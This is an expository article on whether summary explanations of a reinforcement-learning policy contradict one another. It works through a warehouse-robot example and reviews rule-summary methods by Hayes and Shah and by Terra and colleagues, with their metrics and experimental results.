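# Coherence of Local and Global Explanations of a Reinforcement-Learning Agent

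## What it means for explanations of one policy to agree

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, through trial and reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, together with the next state. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. The state usually consists of several features; for a warehouse robot these might be the battery charge, the position and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action (Saulières, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For complicated tasks the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights when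 the robot will stop or drive on.

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps, or one action. A local explanation covers one action in one state ("I waited just now because a pallet blocked the aisle"). A global explanation covers the policy over all states, or over large groups of them, and often consists of a few summary statements such as "when the battery is low, I recharge". *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses the word "summary" for the policy descriptions that Hayes and Shah generated for robot controllers in 2017.

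The statements in a summary of a policy can each be mostly right and still contradict each other, because two of them can cover the same state and name different actions for it. A set of statements is coherent if it has no such contradictions. This differs from a better-known problem that *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) mentions in its review of evaluation methods, where two explanation algorithms give conflicting accounts of the same model on the same input. Here the contradiction is within a single summary of one policy, often produced by one algorithm.

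### From numbers to statements

A sentence about low batteries can be checked only once "low" is defined. A predicate is a function that turns a number in the state into a word, in the simplest case by comparing one feature with a threshold. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines a predicate for feature f that is true when the value of f in state s exceeds a limit l, and false otherwise. With a limit of 30 percent, batteries at 12 and 29 percent count as low and a battery at 31 percent counts as high. Applying all the predicates to a state gives a row of true and false values. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) also builds its explanations from such rows. A condition is a combination of predicate values, such as "battery low and aisle blocked", and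 describes a group of states.

Most of these methods need a record of states, actions and rewards, called replay data, to find out which actions go with which conditions. Terra and colleagues made their replay data by running trained agents in their environments for about 10,000 time steps.

Suppose that the record of a warehouse robot holds 100 states, and that two predicates describe each of them.

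| Battery | Aisle | Recorded states | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | blocked | 10 | recharged in 6, waited in 4 |
| low | clear | 30 | recharged in all |
| high | blocked | 20 | waited in all |
| high | clear | 40 | went forward in all |

Someone summarises this record in two sentences: "I recharge when the battery is low" and "I wait when the aisle is blocked." The robot recharged in 36 of the 40 states where the battery is low (90 percent) and waited in 24 of the 30 where the aisle is blocked (80 percent), so a person who checked each sentence separately would probably accept both. But both sentences apply to the ten states in the top row, where they give different actions. An operator who has read both does not know what the robot will do in those states. Terra and colleagues point out that people may well read such sentences as rules and expect the same action whenever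 the condition holds.

### What to compare with what

The most obvious comparison is between a statement and the policy. Precision is the share of states meeting the statement's condition in which the policy takes the stated action. The two statements here have precisions of 90 and 80 percent. Coverage is the share of states to which at least one statement applies. It is 60 percent here because neither statement applies to a charged robot in a clear aisle. Fidelity is how well the actions predicted from the whole set of statements match those the policy takes. Computing it requires a prediction in every state, including those where the statements contradict each other and those where none applies.

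Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) faced this difficulty in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, where they approximated opaque classifiers with sets of if-then rules. When several rules applied to a case, they used the one that agreed most often with the classifier, and when none applied, they used the most common label among the uncovered cases. On the robot's record, this method uses the recharging sentence in all ten disputed states, because that sentence is right 90 percent of the time and the waiting sentence 80 percent. The recharging sentence is right in six of the ten. The default for uncovered states is "go forward", which is right in all 40. Fidelity is then 30 + 20 + 6 + 40, or 96 percent, even though the two sentences contradict each other in a tenth of the record, and the reader doesn't see the tie-break. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024)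 objects that when a learner resolves conflicts afterwards, the meaning of a rule depends on things outside the rule. Here, the tie-break changes "I wait when the aisle is blocked" to "I wait when the aisle is blocked, unless the battery is low", but the printed sentence omits the exception.

Coherence instead requires comparing statements with one another. Lakkaraju and Caruana scored the two comparisons separately. Their disagreement score adds up, rule by rule, the cases in which the classifier's label differs from the rule's; for the robot that is 4 + 6 = 10. Their overlap score counts the cases that meet the conditions of two rules at once, which for this pair is also 10 (or 20 under their formula, which counts the pair in both orders). But the overlap score doesn't take into account what the rules predict. "I recharge when the battery is low" and "I recharge at the end of a shift" overlap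 on many evenings without conflicting, since both lead a reader to the same action. So the number of overlaps is at best an upper limit on the number of conflicts.

A summary can also be compared with the local explanations of the states it groups. Some mismatches are easy to see. The robot waited in four low-battery states, and a correct local explanation of any of them ("I am waiting because the aisle is blocked") contradicts the general sentence about recharging. Other mismatches do not change the counts. Suppose that in some of the 30 low-and-clear states the robot went to the charger because it had no orders left, and would have gone with a full battery too. The local explanation cites the empty order list and the summary cites the battery, but both name the action the robot took, so precision is unchanged and the statements do not conflict. The summary still gives a wrong reason for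 those states, and someone who relies on it will be surprised by what the robot does when it has a low battery and a long list of orders.

Collecting local explanations does not by itself produce a global one. Lakkaraju and Caruana criticise Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier approach, which conveyed a classifier's global behaviour through local explanations of selected cases, because it left unclear which explanation applied to which region of the input space. Dembinsky and colleagues note that one can aggregate scores for single explanations into a global score, but explanations with a high average score can still contradict one another to any degree.

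Researchers have studied some of these comparisons much more than others. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups measure fidelity directly. Only one group, drawn from five publications, measures overlap, and they classify it under parsimony, the preference for short explanations. One of their seven quality criteria is called consistency, but it means that repeated runs give stable explanations. None of the seven covers whether two statements about a model contradict each other.

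Some experimental evidence also suggests that a good score on one comparison does not guarantee a good score on another. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight policies from different random starts on each of two control tasks and extracted condition-action rules from their logs, using the same predicates for every policy on a task. Pairs of rule sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.56, meaning that 56 percent of what either set contained was in both. On fresh states, the policies behind them took the same action 51.4 percent of the time, which Liu calls indistinguishable from chance. The study is a single-author preprint on small benchmark tasks, and it compares different policies rather than explanations of one policy. It therefore bears on coherence only by analogy, as a reason not to infer that behaviour agrees because descriptions do.

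### A definition of conflict

Write a summary statement as a pair (c, a), where c is a condition and a an action. Two statements (c₁, a₁) and (c₂, a₂) conflict if

- some possible state meets both c₁ and c₂, and
- a₁ ≠ a₂.

A set of statements is coherent if no two of them conflict. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, define conflict between classification rules in the same way and call it negative overlap. They represent background knowledge as a logical formula B that every real case must satisfy. Two rules overlap exactly when B, c₁ and c₂ can all be true, which a standard solver for logical formulas can decide. Running the solver once for each pair of rules with different outcomes finds every conflict in the set.

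A small example of theirs illustrates the test. One rule gives outcome 1 to people with a salary and a weight above 90. Another gives outcome 0 to people with a size above 120 and a weight below 85. No weight fits both rules, so they cannot conflict. A third rule gives outcome 1 and requires, among other things, a weight above 80 and a size other than 140. A person of weight 82 and size 130 can meet both this rule and the outcome-0 rule, so those two conflict.

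Whether two explanations conflict depends on what they state and on which situations are possible. If the warehouse software never let a robot with a low battery enter an aisle that could become blocked, the same two sentences about recharging and waiting would be coherent. Because conflict does not depend on the policy, a person with no access to the robot can test for it, but passing the test proves little about the robot.

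The narrowest form of conflict is a duplicated condition, where the same condition is listed under two actions. Terra and colleagues measure ambiguity by the number of duplicated conditions. That number is zero for the two warehouse sentences, because "battery low" and "aisle blocked" are different conditions.

If the policy is deterministic, precision and conflict constrain each other. In any state where two statements conflict, the policy takes at most one of the two named actions, so at least one statement is wrong there. The errors of the two statements, added up, are therefore at least as many as the states they dispute. With n₁ and n₂ for the number of states each statement covers, p₁ and p₂ for their precisions, and n₁₂ for the number of states they dispute:

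n₁₂ ≤ (1 − p₁)·n₁ + (1 − p₂)·n₂

For the robot, the right-hand side is 0.10 × 40 + 0.20 × 30 = 10, and the two sentences conflict in exactly ten states, so every error in either sentence occurs in one of those states. It follows that statements that are right in every possible state cannot conflict. If two statements do conflict, at least one is false in some state, but the conflict alone is not enough to tell which.

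*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) defines a complete explanation of a deterministic policy as a human-readable function that returns the policy's own action in every state. Because a function has one output for each input, a complete explanation cannot contradict itself. A list of summary statements lacks this guarantee and, partly because it is short, may give two actions for a state or none.

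### Two causes of conflict

One cause is that the predicates are too coarse to separate states that the policy treats differently. Suppose that in a blocked aisle the robot heads for the charger if its battery is below 15 percent and otherwise waits, while "low" means anything up to 30 percent. Of the ten low-and-blocked states, six were below 15 percent and four above. Any sentence that uses only "low" and "blocked" to assign an action to these states is wrong in at least four of them. Narrowing one sentence to "I wait when the aisle is blocked and the battery is high" removes the contradiction, but the recharging sentence still fails in the four states where the robot waits. Adding another level, "very low", for batteries below 15 percent removes the errors but makes the sentences longer. Then "I recharge when the battery is very low, or when it is low and the aisle is clear" holds in all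 36 states it covers, "I wait when the aisle is blocked and the battery is not very low" holds in all 24, and no state meets both conditions. Terra and colleagues attribute the duplicated conditions they find to this step from numbers to words, and in their experiments the duplicates became rarer on average as they added levels.

The other cause is an incomplete sample. Take the same robot and the same two predicates, but suppose the states were recorded in a week when every robot that met a blocked aisle happened to have a charged battery, so the ten states in the top row of the table are missing. "I recharge when the battery is low" is now right in 30 of 30 recorded states and "I wait when the aisle is blocked" in 20 of 20. Both explanations have perfect precision, and they share no recorded state. They still conflict, because a robot can meet a blocked aisle with a low battery, and the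 first time one does, at least one explanation will turn out false. The inequality above does not rule this out, because it covers only the states counted, and the count left out those with both a low battery and a blocked aisle. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) treat coherence as a formal requirement on explanations of single decisions in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, and trace its violation to explanations that are valid only within the sample.

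The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A gap in the record contains no states to show where a finer predicate's threshold should go, so one has to record more states or claim less. Recording more states does not help when a predicate lumps 12 percent together with 29. One can tell which cause is at work from the recorded states that meet both conditions. If there are none, the sample is probably the cause. If there are some and the actions in them are mixed, the predicates probably are. If the robot had recharged in all ten, the existing predicates would have been good enough, and the waiting sentence would only have needed the condition "and the battery is high".

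Mixed actions can also come from randomness in how the agent chooses. A stochastic policy may recharge one time and wait another in exactly the same state, and an agent still in training often picks actions partly at random to explore. Liu encountered this on Acrobot, a benchmark task in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. He drew rules from randomly sampled training actions, then tested them against policies that always took their top-ranked action. Settling conflicts in favour of the more confident rule gave worse results than settling them at random. When he rebuilt the rules from top-ranked actions, favouring the more confident rule gave better results, though he does not claim to know the exact mechanism. This is a reason to check how the recorded actions were chosen before changing a threshold.

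### Coherent and false

Coherence is easy to achieve if explanations don't have to be true. The single statement "I always wait" covers all 100 states and has no other statement to conflict with, but it is right in only 24 of them. A pair of statements can be even less accurate. "I recharge when the battery is high" and "I wait when the battery is low" are perfectly coherent and together cover every state without overlap, but the first is right in none of its 60 states and the second in four of its 40, which gives a fidelity of 4 percent.

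A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each state follows exactly one path through the tree, so the paths never overlap, as Siala and colleagues observe. Saulières lists 17 works that explain a policy by training a decision tree to imitate it. These trees are all coherent by construction, so their coherence is no evidence that they imitate the policy well.

Explanations can also be coherent because they leave some states out. "I recharge when the battery is low and the aisle is clear", "I wait when the battery is high and the aisle is blocked" and "I go forward when the battery is high and the aisle is clear" are correct in every recorded state to which they apply, and no two of them conflict. Together they cover 90 percent of the recorded states. The other 10 percent are those with a low battery and a blocked aisle, which an operator would most want to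 ask about.

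## Autonomous Policy Explanation: summarising when a robot takes each action

The two warehouse sentences, about recharging and waiting, are of a kind that software can write. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that generates such sentences for people who work alongside robots. A co-worker may be able to read a robot's control code and still not learn from it how the robot will behave, particularly when a statistical method produced the controller. Their system lets the co-worker ask questions instead, and the questions take three forms:

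- "When do you wait?" asks for the conditions under which the robot takes an action.
- "What do you do when the battery is low?" asks for the action that goes with a condition.
- "Why didn't you wait?" asks about one occasion.

The first question needs a global explanation and the last needs a local one. The second can need either, depending on how many states the condition describes.

Hayes and Shah applied the system to controllers written as conditional logic, to tabular reinforcement learning (where the agent keeps a table of values for states and actions) and to deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. Their test domains were discrete, continuous and multi-agent, according to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and the evaluation compared the generated descriptions with those written by experts. This is a sensible test of whether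 a description fits the robot but a weak test of whether two descriptions agree, because an expert asked about recharging and then about waiting might well give the same two answers as the software, even if those answers conflict.

### From recorded states to a sentence

The method needs Boolean (true-or-false) predicates and a phrase for each. For example, *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) pairs a predicate for being in the central hallway with the words "X is in the central hallway". With n predicates there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, here called cells. To answer "when do you wait?", the system finds the cells that contain the recorded states in which the robot waited. It then looks for the shortest logical expression that is true in those cells and false in the others.

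The search uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s for simplifying Boolean functions. Suppose a robot waits if the aisle is blocked and another robot is behind it, or if the aisle is clear and it has no orders. Each cell can be written as three digits, for "aisle blocked", "robot behind" and "no orders", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The robot waits in cells 110, 111, 011 and 001.

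The first stage merges cells that differ in one digit and replaces that digit with a dash. Cells 110 and 111 become 11-, which means the robot waits when the aisle is blocked and a robot is behind it, whether or not it has orders. Similarly, 011 and 001 become 0-1, and 111 and 011 become -11. Merging continues until no two strings can combine.

The second stage picks the fewest strings that together cover all the original cells. Only 11- covers 110 and only 0-1 covers 001, so the cover must include both. These two also cover the remaining cells, which makes -11 redundant. A sentence template then puts the chosen strings into words. It ignores the dashes, joins the predicates within each string with "and", and joins the strings with "or": "I wait when the aisle is blocked and a robot is behind me, or when the aisle is clear and I have no orders."

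### The cell that disappears

The warehouse robot has two predicates and three actions. In the table below, the first digit is 1 if the battery is low and the second is 1 if the aisle is blocked.

| Action | Cells where the robot took it | After merging | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| recharge | 11, 10 | 1- | I recharge when the battery is low |
| wait | 11, 01 | -1 | I wait when the aisle is blocked |
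| go forward | 00 | 00 | I go forward when the battery is high and the aisle is clear |

Cell 11, with a low battery and a blocked aisle, is in both of the first two rows. Before merging, the conflict is easy to see because the same condition is listed under both recharging and waiting. After merging, the condition appears in neither sentence. The number of duplicated conditions falls from one to zero, although the robot is as unpredictable in those ten states as before.

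A duplicate survives only if the same string remains on both lists at the end, for instance because the shared cell had no neighbour to merge with under either action. Counting surviving duplicates can therefore miss any number of conflicts like the one over cell 11. Terra and colleagues found surviving duplicates in one of their tests of the method and attributed them to the algorithm running separately for each action.

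Detecting these conflicts would take little computation, because the system has the lists of cells before it starts merging and would only need to look for cells that are on two lists. Exact minimisation neither adds nor removes cells, so two finished sentences overlap in exactly the cells that their actions share. The finished set is therefore coherent if and only if no cell contains two different actions.

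Removing the conflicts is harder. If each action's sentence has to hold in every state where the robot took that action, both sentences must cover the shared cell, so a better search algorithm won't help. Removing the conflict requires either adding a predicate that splits the cell or letting one sentence leave out some of the states it was meant to describe.

The algorithm can also create a conflict where no cell is shared. Quine-McCluskey can treat some cells as "don't care", meaning that the expression may be true or false there, whichever makes it shorter. Cells with no recorded states are natural candidates. In the week when no robot with a low battery met a blocked aisle, cell 11 is empty. Exact minimisation then gives "I recharge when the battery is low and the aisle is clear" and "I wait when the battery is high and the aisle is blocked", which do not conflict. If cell 11 is a "don't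 care", the expression for recharging merges cells 10 and 11, the expression for waiting merges cells 01 and 11, and the two original sentences return. Each is one predicate shorter than its exact version, but both now cover cell 11, where no action has been recorded.

### Asking the other two questions

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the three questions to teams of agents. For a "what" question, their algorithm reports the most frequent action of each agent under the stated condition. Applied to the warehouse record, this rule gives:

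- aisle blocked: wait (24 of 30 states)
- battery low: recharge (36 of 40)
- battery low and aisle blocked: recharge (6 of 10)

Each answer is right about most of the states it covers, but the third contradicts the first. An operator who asks only the third question gets the answer "I recharge" and isn't told that the robot waited four times out of ten. The "when" and "what" answers can also conflict, since "I wait when the aisle is blocked" includes the ten states for which the "what" answer is to recharge.

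A "why didn't you?" question about one action can expose a gap that the policy summary hides. Suppose the robot meets a blocked aisle with a low battery and goes off to recharge, and the operator asks why it didn't wait. A useful answer names a difference between the present situation and the condition for waiting. But the condition for waiting is "aisle blocked", and the aisle is blocked, so the robot can't name a difference using only the aisle and battery predicates.

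*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the query answers of Boggess and colleagues look like local explanations but describe likely paths rather than one particular run of the system. It also concludes that the explanations are reliable because they come directly from the module that generates the behaviour. That seems too generous, because both warehouse sentences come directly from the robot's behaviour, yet an operator who relied on both would expect two different actions in the same state.

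### "Only when" and "whenever"

Despite these problems, the method covers every recorded state. The sentence for an action holds in every state where the robot took that action, even rare ones. Terra and colleagues confirmed this wherever the method produced sentences.

"I wait when the aisle is blocked" could mean that the robot waits *only* when the aisle is blocked, which is true of all 24 states in which it waited. It could also mean that the robot waits *whenever* the aisle is blocked, which is true of 24 of the 30 states in which the aisle was blocked. Collecting the states for an action and covering all of them guarantees only the first meaning. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which builds on Hayes and Shah's queries, accordingly describes the aim of a "when" question as finding the necessary conditions for a task.

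The two warehouse sentences don't conflict if we read them as "only when" statements. When the robot has a low battery and the aisle is blocked, both sentences allow that it may recharge or wait. They conflict when a reader treats them as rules for predicting the next action. Printing "only when" would therefore be more accurate but somewhat less useful, because an operator who sees a robot with a low battery in front of a blocked aisle could rule out that it will go forward, but could not tell whether it will recharge or wait.

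### When an action turns up everywhere

Because the summary covers every state, a single state counts as much as twenty. Suppose that in two unusual states out of the 100, the warehouse robot stops in a clear aisle to let a person pass, once with a low battery and once with a high one. It has then waited in 26 states, with at least one in each of the four cells. The four cells merge into a string of two dashes, which leaves the template no condition to print. Read as a rule, the result is "I always wait", which is right in 26 percent of the states. It conflicts with the recharging sentence in 40 states and with the going-forward sentence in another 40, whereas the earlier set of sentences had conflicts in ten states.

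Terra and colleagues got no explanation from the method in two of their four test environments because the recorded actions filled all the possible cells. More data makes this more likely, since a new state can add a cell to an action's list but cannot remove one. An agent that sometimes explores at random will eventually try every action in every cell. A longer record is the remedy for conflicts in situations nobody has recorded, but it can make this method less informative about the situations already in the record.

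### The price of more predicates

Finer predicates would separate many of the states that now share a cell, but they require much more computation. Terra and colleagues give the complexity of Quine-McCluskey as 3ⁿ/n for n predicates. They also note that Boolean predicates need three functions to express "low", "medium" and "high". For a robot with five features, going from one predicate per feature to three raises n from 5 to 15, and the value of the formula from about 49 to about 957,000.

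One way to keep the number down is to use only the predicates relevant to the question. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* uses domain knowledge to select a subset of features for each query. This selection can also reduce coherence. If the warehouse robot had recharged in all ten of the disputed states, the two predicates together would have been enough to prevent the sentences from conflicting. But if someone decides that only the aisle is relevant to waiting, the method produces "I wait when the aisle is blocked" and the conflict returns.

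Hayes himself came to regard the cost as prohibitive. With Tabrez and Leonard he wrote in 2021 that the 2017 solution is exponential in memory and runtime, which rules it out for most real-world problems. Their replacement treats the choice of predicates as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Each predicate j has a cost cⱼ, such as the length of its phrase, and a variable xⱼ that is 1 if the explanation uses it and 0 if not. The program minimises

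Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L · Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ

on the condition that at least one chosen predicate covers each state the explanation has to describe. The second term is a penalty. L is a large number, and vₖⱼ is 1 if predicate j also covers state k, where k is one of the states on the route that the listener ought to take.

Unlike Hayes and Shah, Tabrez and colleagues want to correct another agent's mistaken beliefs, for example by telling a person in a burning building which areas to avoid. "The center hallway is on fire" covers some places where there is no fire, but it's short and still sends the person the right way. They report an improvement of several orders of magnitude in computation time and in the size of problem they can handle.

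Such a sentence no longer matches its target states exactly, so if one used the program to summarise actions, conflicts could spread beyond the cells that two actions share. The penalty could discourage these conflicts if k ranged over the states in which the robot did something else, because a condition for waiting would then be penalised for every recharging state it covers. On the warehouse record, "aisle blocked" would be penalised for six such states. But the program must also cover the four states in which the robot waited with a low battery, and no combination of the two predicates covers those four without the six. It would therefore choose the same condition as before, despite the penalty.

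## Counting and removing duplicated conditions in textual explanations

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Telecommunications* (Terra, 2026) says the Clustering-Based Summarizer was developed because Hayes and Shah's method requires too much computation when there are many predicates. Terra and colleagues tested the summarizer on four tasks and counted the duplicated conditions in its explanations as a sign of how coherent they were. They then tried to reduce the duplicates by redefining "low" and "high".

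An operator asks a question such as "When will you wait?" A language model translates it into a database query, which fetches the recorded states in which the robot waited. The summarizer reduces those states to a list of conditions, and a fixed template prints them, joined by "or". The researchers also tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out some information and made errors in presenting the rest.

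### Where "low" ends

An expert can set the thresholds by hand. Without an expert, one could split each feature at its median, but if many recorded values lie close to the median, nearly identical states get different words. Terra and colleagues instead train a small decision tree for each feature to predict the action from that feature alone. Each tree has at most as many leaves as they want levels, and the values at which it splits become the thresholds.

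Training picks the splits that leave groups in which the agent mostly takes one action. The measure for this is the Gini impurity,

G = 1 − Σₐ pₐ²

where pₐ is the share of a group's states in which the agent took action a. A group with only one action has G = 0. The warehouse record has 36 recharging states, 24 waiting and 40 going forward, which gives G = 0.65. Splitting the battery charge at 30 percent produces a low group with 36 recharging and 4 waiting states (G = 0.18) and a high group with 20 waiting and 40 going forward (G = 0.44). Their weighted average is 0.34. Suppose also that half of the 30 low-and-clear states were below 15 percent. A split at 15 percent would then lower the average only to 0.49, so a tree with two end points splits at 30.

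A tree with three end points could split at both values and separate the six blocked-aisle states in which the robot recharged from the four in which it waited. But the second split lowers the average by less than 0.01, because the tree is trained on the battery alone and the 15 percent mark matters only when the aisle is blocked. A split on a chance pattern among the charged robots could easily lower it more. Choosing thresholds one feature at a time can therefore miss the threshold that would resolve a conflict between two features.

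The thresholds that suit the data may also differ from the ones people use. In one of the paper's examples, an expert on mobile networks calls a signal clear above 13 decibels, while the recorded actions separate better at 10. An explanation that uses 10 may be more accurate, but the expert will misread it unless told of the change.

### Clusters and rare states

Each feature now has one number for its level, evenly spaced from −1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The summarizer takes all the states recorded for one action and sorts similar ones into k clusters with k-means. The algorithm places k centres among the states, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps. The researchers choose k by the elbow method: they stop adding clusters once another one hardly makes the clusters tighter.

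Within a cluster, the summarizer ranks the distinct combinations of levels by how often they occur. It keeps them from the top until they make up a set share of the cluster, called the inclusion threshold. The condition then consists of every predicate that has the same level in all the combinations kept. (The sample answer in the paper also gives some predicates as ranges, such as "between Low to Medium".)

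For the warehouse robot with two battery levels, the same 100 states can give three different explanations. All three include "I go forward when the battery is high and the aisle is clear".

| Clusters for recharging and for waiting | Inclusion threshold | I recharge when | I wait when | Duplicated conditions | Disputed states | Uncovered states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one each | 70% | battery low and aisle clear | battery high and aisle blocked | 0 | 0 | 10 |
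| one each | 100% | battery low | aisle blocked | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| two each | 70% or 100% | battery low and aisle clear, or battery low and aisle blocked | battery high and aisle blocked, or battery low and aisle blocked | 1 | 10 | 0 |

In the top row, the aisle was clear in 30 of the 36 recharging states, or 83 percent, which is enough to reach the inclusion threshold. The explanation therefore omits the six recharging states with a blocked aisle, and likewise the four waiting states with a low battery. At a threshold of 100 percent, no states are omitted, but the recharging condition no longer includes the aisle and the waiting condition no longer includes the battery, because these vary among the states for each action. With two clusters per action, every combination of levels keeps its own condition, and "battery low and aisle blocked" appears under both actions. The duplicate count is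 one with two clusters and zero at the 100 percent threshold, although both explanations give two actions for the same ten states.

### Turning sentences back into rules

To test an explanation, Terra and colleagues convert it into rules that give one action for every state. Each condition gets a weight, which settles the choice when a state meets conditions for several actions. Let N_ca be the number of recorded states that meet condition c and in which the agent took action a. N_c is the number of states that meet the condition, N_a the number in which the agent took the action, and N the size of the record. The researchers compared four weights:

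- w₁ = N_ca / N_a
- w₂ = N_ca / N_c
- w₃ = N_ca / N
- w₄ = w₁ · w₃

The paper prints the same formula for w₁ and w₂, but the one for w₂ is almost certainly an error. The paper describes w₂ as the percentage of an action taken under the same condition, which implies that the denominator should be N_c. The two weights also gave different accuracies in the experiments (60.3 and 68.3 percent).

On this reading, w₂ is the precision of a statement. It is higher for the robot's recharging sentence than for its waiting sentence, so the rules yield recharging in the ten disputed states. With w₁, the two statements would tie at a weight of 1, because each covers every state in which the robot took the action it describes. In the experiments, w₂ had the best accuracy and F1 score of the four weights, and the researchers kept it for the later tests. If a state meets several conditions for one action,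 the rules add up their weights, so an action can also win because more of its conditions fit.

A state that meets no condition gets the action of the nearest one, by straight-line distance to the middle of the condition's levels.

The length of an explanation is its number of conditions. Writing C^a for the set of conditions listed under action a, the number of duplicates is

E_dup = |{c : c ∈ C^a and c ∈ C^b for some a ≠ b}|

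A condition shared by several actions counts once, and every condition has equal weight regardless of how many states it describes. Another measure is the share of recorded states that meet no condition.

To measure fidelity, the researchers compare the actions the rules predict with the recorded ones. They report accuracy, recall (the share of an action's occurrences that the rules predict correctly) and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of predictions of that action that are correct). Rules that never predict a rare action therefore get a low F1 score for that action, even if their accuracy is high. Finally, the researchers run the rules in place of the agent and measure the reward obtained.

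### More levels, fewer duplicates

Three of the four tasks are standard benchmarks. In CartPole the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, in LunarLander it fires engines to land a spacecraft, and in MountainCar it rocks an underpowered car back and forth until it gets up a hill. The fourth is a simulated mobile network with seven base stations and 10,000 devices, in which each antenna has an agent that tilts it up or down by one degree or leaves it alone. The agent's reward depends on whether the signal is strong and clear enough. All the agents are deep Q-networks, which estimate the total reward each action will lead to and take the action with the highest estimate.

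Terra and colleagues generated the explanations and measured their fidelity on the same recordings of about 10,000 steps, so the fidelity scores do not measure how well the explanations would predict new behaviour. The reward tests on the benchmarks used ten episodes with random seeds 0 to 9, and the recordings began with the same seeds.

Averaged over the tasks, the number of levels had these effects:

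| Levels per feature | Duplicated conditions | Conditions in total | Uncovered states (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 59.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 4.0 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 17.6 | 5.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 75.1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 21.3 | 5.5 | 75.1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 20.6 | 6.7 | 74.3 |

Duplicates became rarer and F1 rose by 16 points as the number of levels increased, up to five. This fits the view that coarse predicates cause many of the conflicts. But the explanation also had about a third more conditions and left somewhat more states uncovered.

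Part of the decline in duplicates comes from having more possible conditions. The antenna agent's state has five features, which allow 32 combinations with two levels and 16,807 with seven. This makes two actions much less likely to end up with exactly the same condition, even if their conditions overlap as much as before. Still, the rise in F1 suggests that the finer levels also separated some states that the agents treat differently. There is no such sign between five levels and seven, where duplicates fell from 0.8 to 0.3 but F1 also fell slightly and more states were left uncovered.

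F1 can also improve while the number of duplicates rises. In MountainCar, going from two levels to three raised F1 from 60.9 to 77.5 and duplicates from 2.8 to 3.5. The state in this task has only two features, position and velocity, so two levels allow four complete conditions for three actions. At two levels, the rules had an accuracy of 87.9 percent but a recall of 62.7 percent, close to two thirds, which suggests that they almost never predicted one of the three actions. At five levels, recall reached 91.6 percent and F1 reached 86.9, with 1.9 duplicates.

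Letting the tree choose the thresholds raised F1 in all four tasks compared with using the median, but had no consistent effect on duplicates. In LunarLander, the median gave fewer duplicates (1.8 against 2.9), but it did so by leaving more states uncovered (27.6 percent against 6.8 percent), and its F1 was only 22.3.

### Moving a threshold

Terra and colleagues also wrote a procedure that starts from the duplicated conditions. For each one, it collects the recorded states that meet the condition and trains a decision tree to separate them by action. Each split in the tree is a candidate threshold. The procedure substitutes it for the nearest existing threshold for the same feature, generates the explanation again, and records the number of duplicates and the F1 score. If the best candidate so far raises F1, it becomes the new starting point. Finally, the procedure returns the thresholds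 that gave the fewest duplicates.

Suppose the warehouse robot's battery has three levels, with "very low" up to 10 percent, "low" up to 30 and "high" above that. As before, in a blocked aisle the robot recharges below 15 percent and otherwise waits. Suppose also that it recharged in six blocked-aisle states, three below 10 percent and three between 10 and 15. The condition "battery low and aisle blocked" then covers the last three of these and the four states in which the robot waited, so it appears under both actions. A tree trained on these seven states splits them at 15 percent. The nearest existing threshold is 10, so the procedure moves it to 15. This removes the duplicate, because "very low and blocked" now covers the six recharging states and "low and blocked" covers only the four waiting states. The change creates no duplicate among the clear-aisle states, because the robot recharged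 at both levels there.

With only two battery levels, the same step makes the explanation worse. The only battery threshold is 30, and moving it to 15 again separates the six states from the four. But the 15 states in which the robot recharged in a clear aisle with between 15 and 30 percent charge now count as "battery high and aisle clear", together with the 40 states in which it went forward. There is still exactly one duplicated condition, but the number of disputed states rises from 10 to 55, and the rules are correct for 85 of the 100 states instead of 96. As printed, the procedure leaves the original thresholds out of its final comparison, so it would return the worse explanation.

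A second procedure ignores duplicates and looks for a higher F1 score. It tests a lower and a higher value for each threshold in turn and keeps whichever works best. Terra and colleagues compared both with unrepaired explanations:

| | Duplicated conditions | F1 (%) | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, six levels, no repair | 0.60 | 75.09 | −31.70 |
| All tasks, duplicate-reducing repair | 0.35 | 75.09 | −35.56 |
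| All tasks, F1-raising repair | 0.80 | 76.18 | −30.69 |
| MountainCar, five levels, no repair | 1.90 | 86.95 | −68.75 |
| MountainCar, duplicate-reducing repair | 0.90 | 87.68 | −63.20 |
| MountainCar, F1-raising repair | 3.50 | 88.90 | −63.40 |

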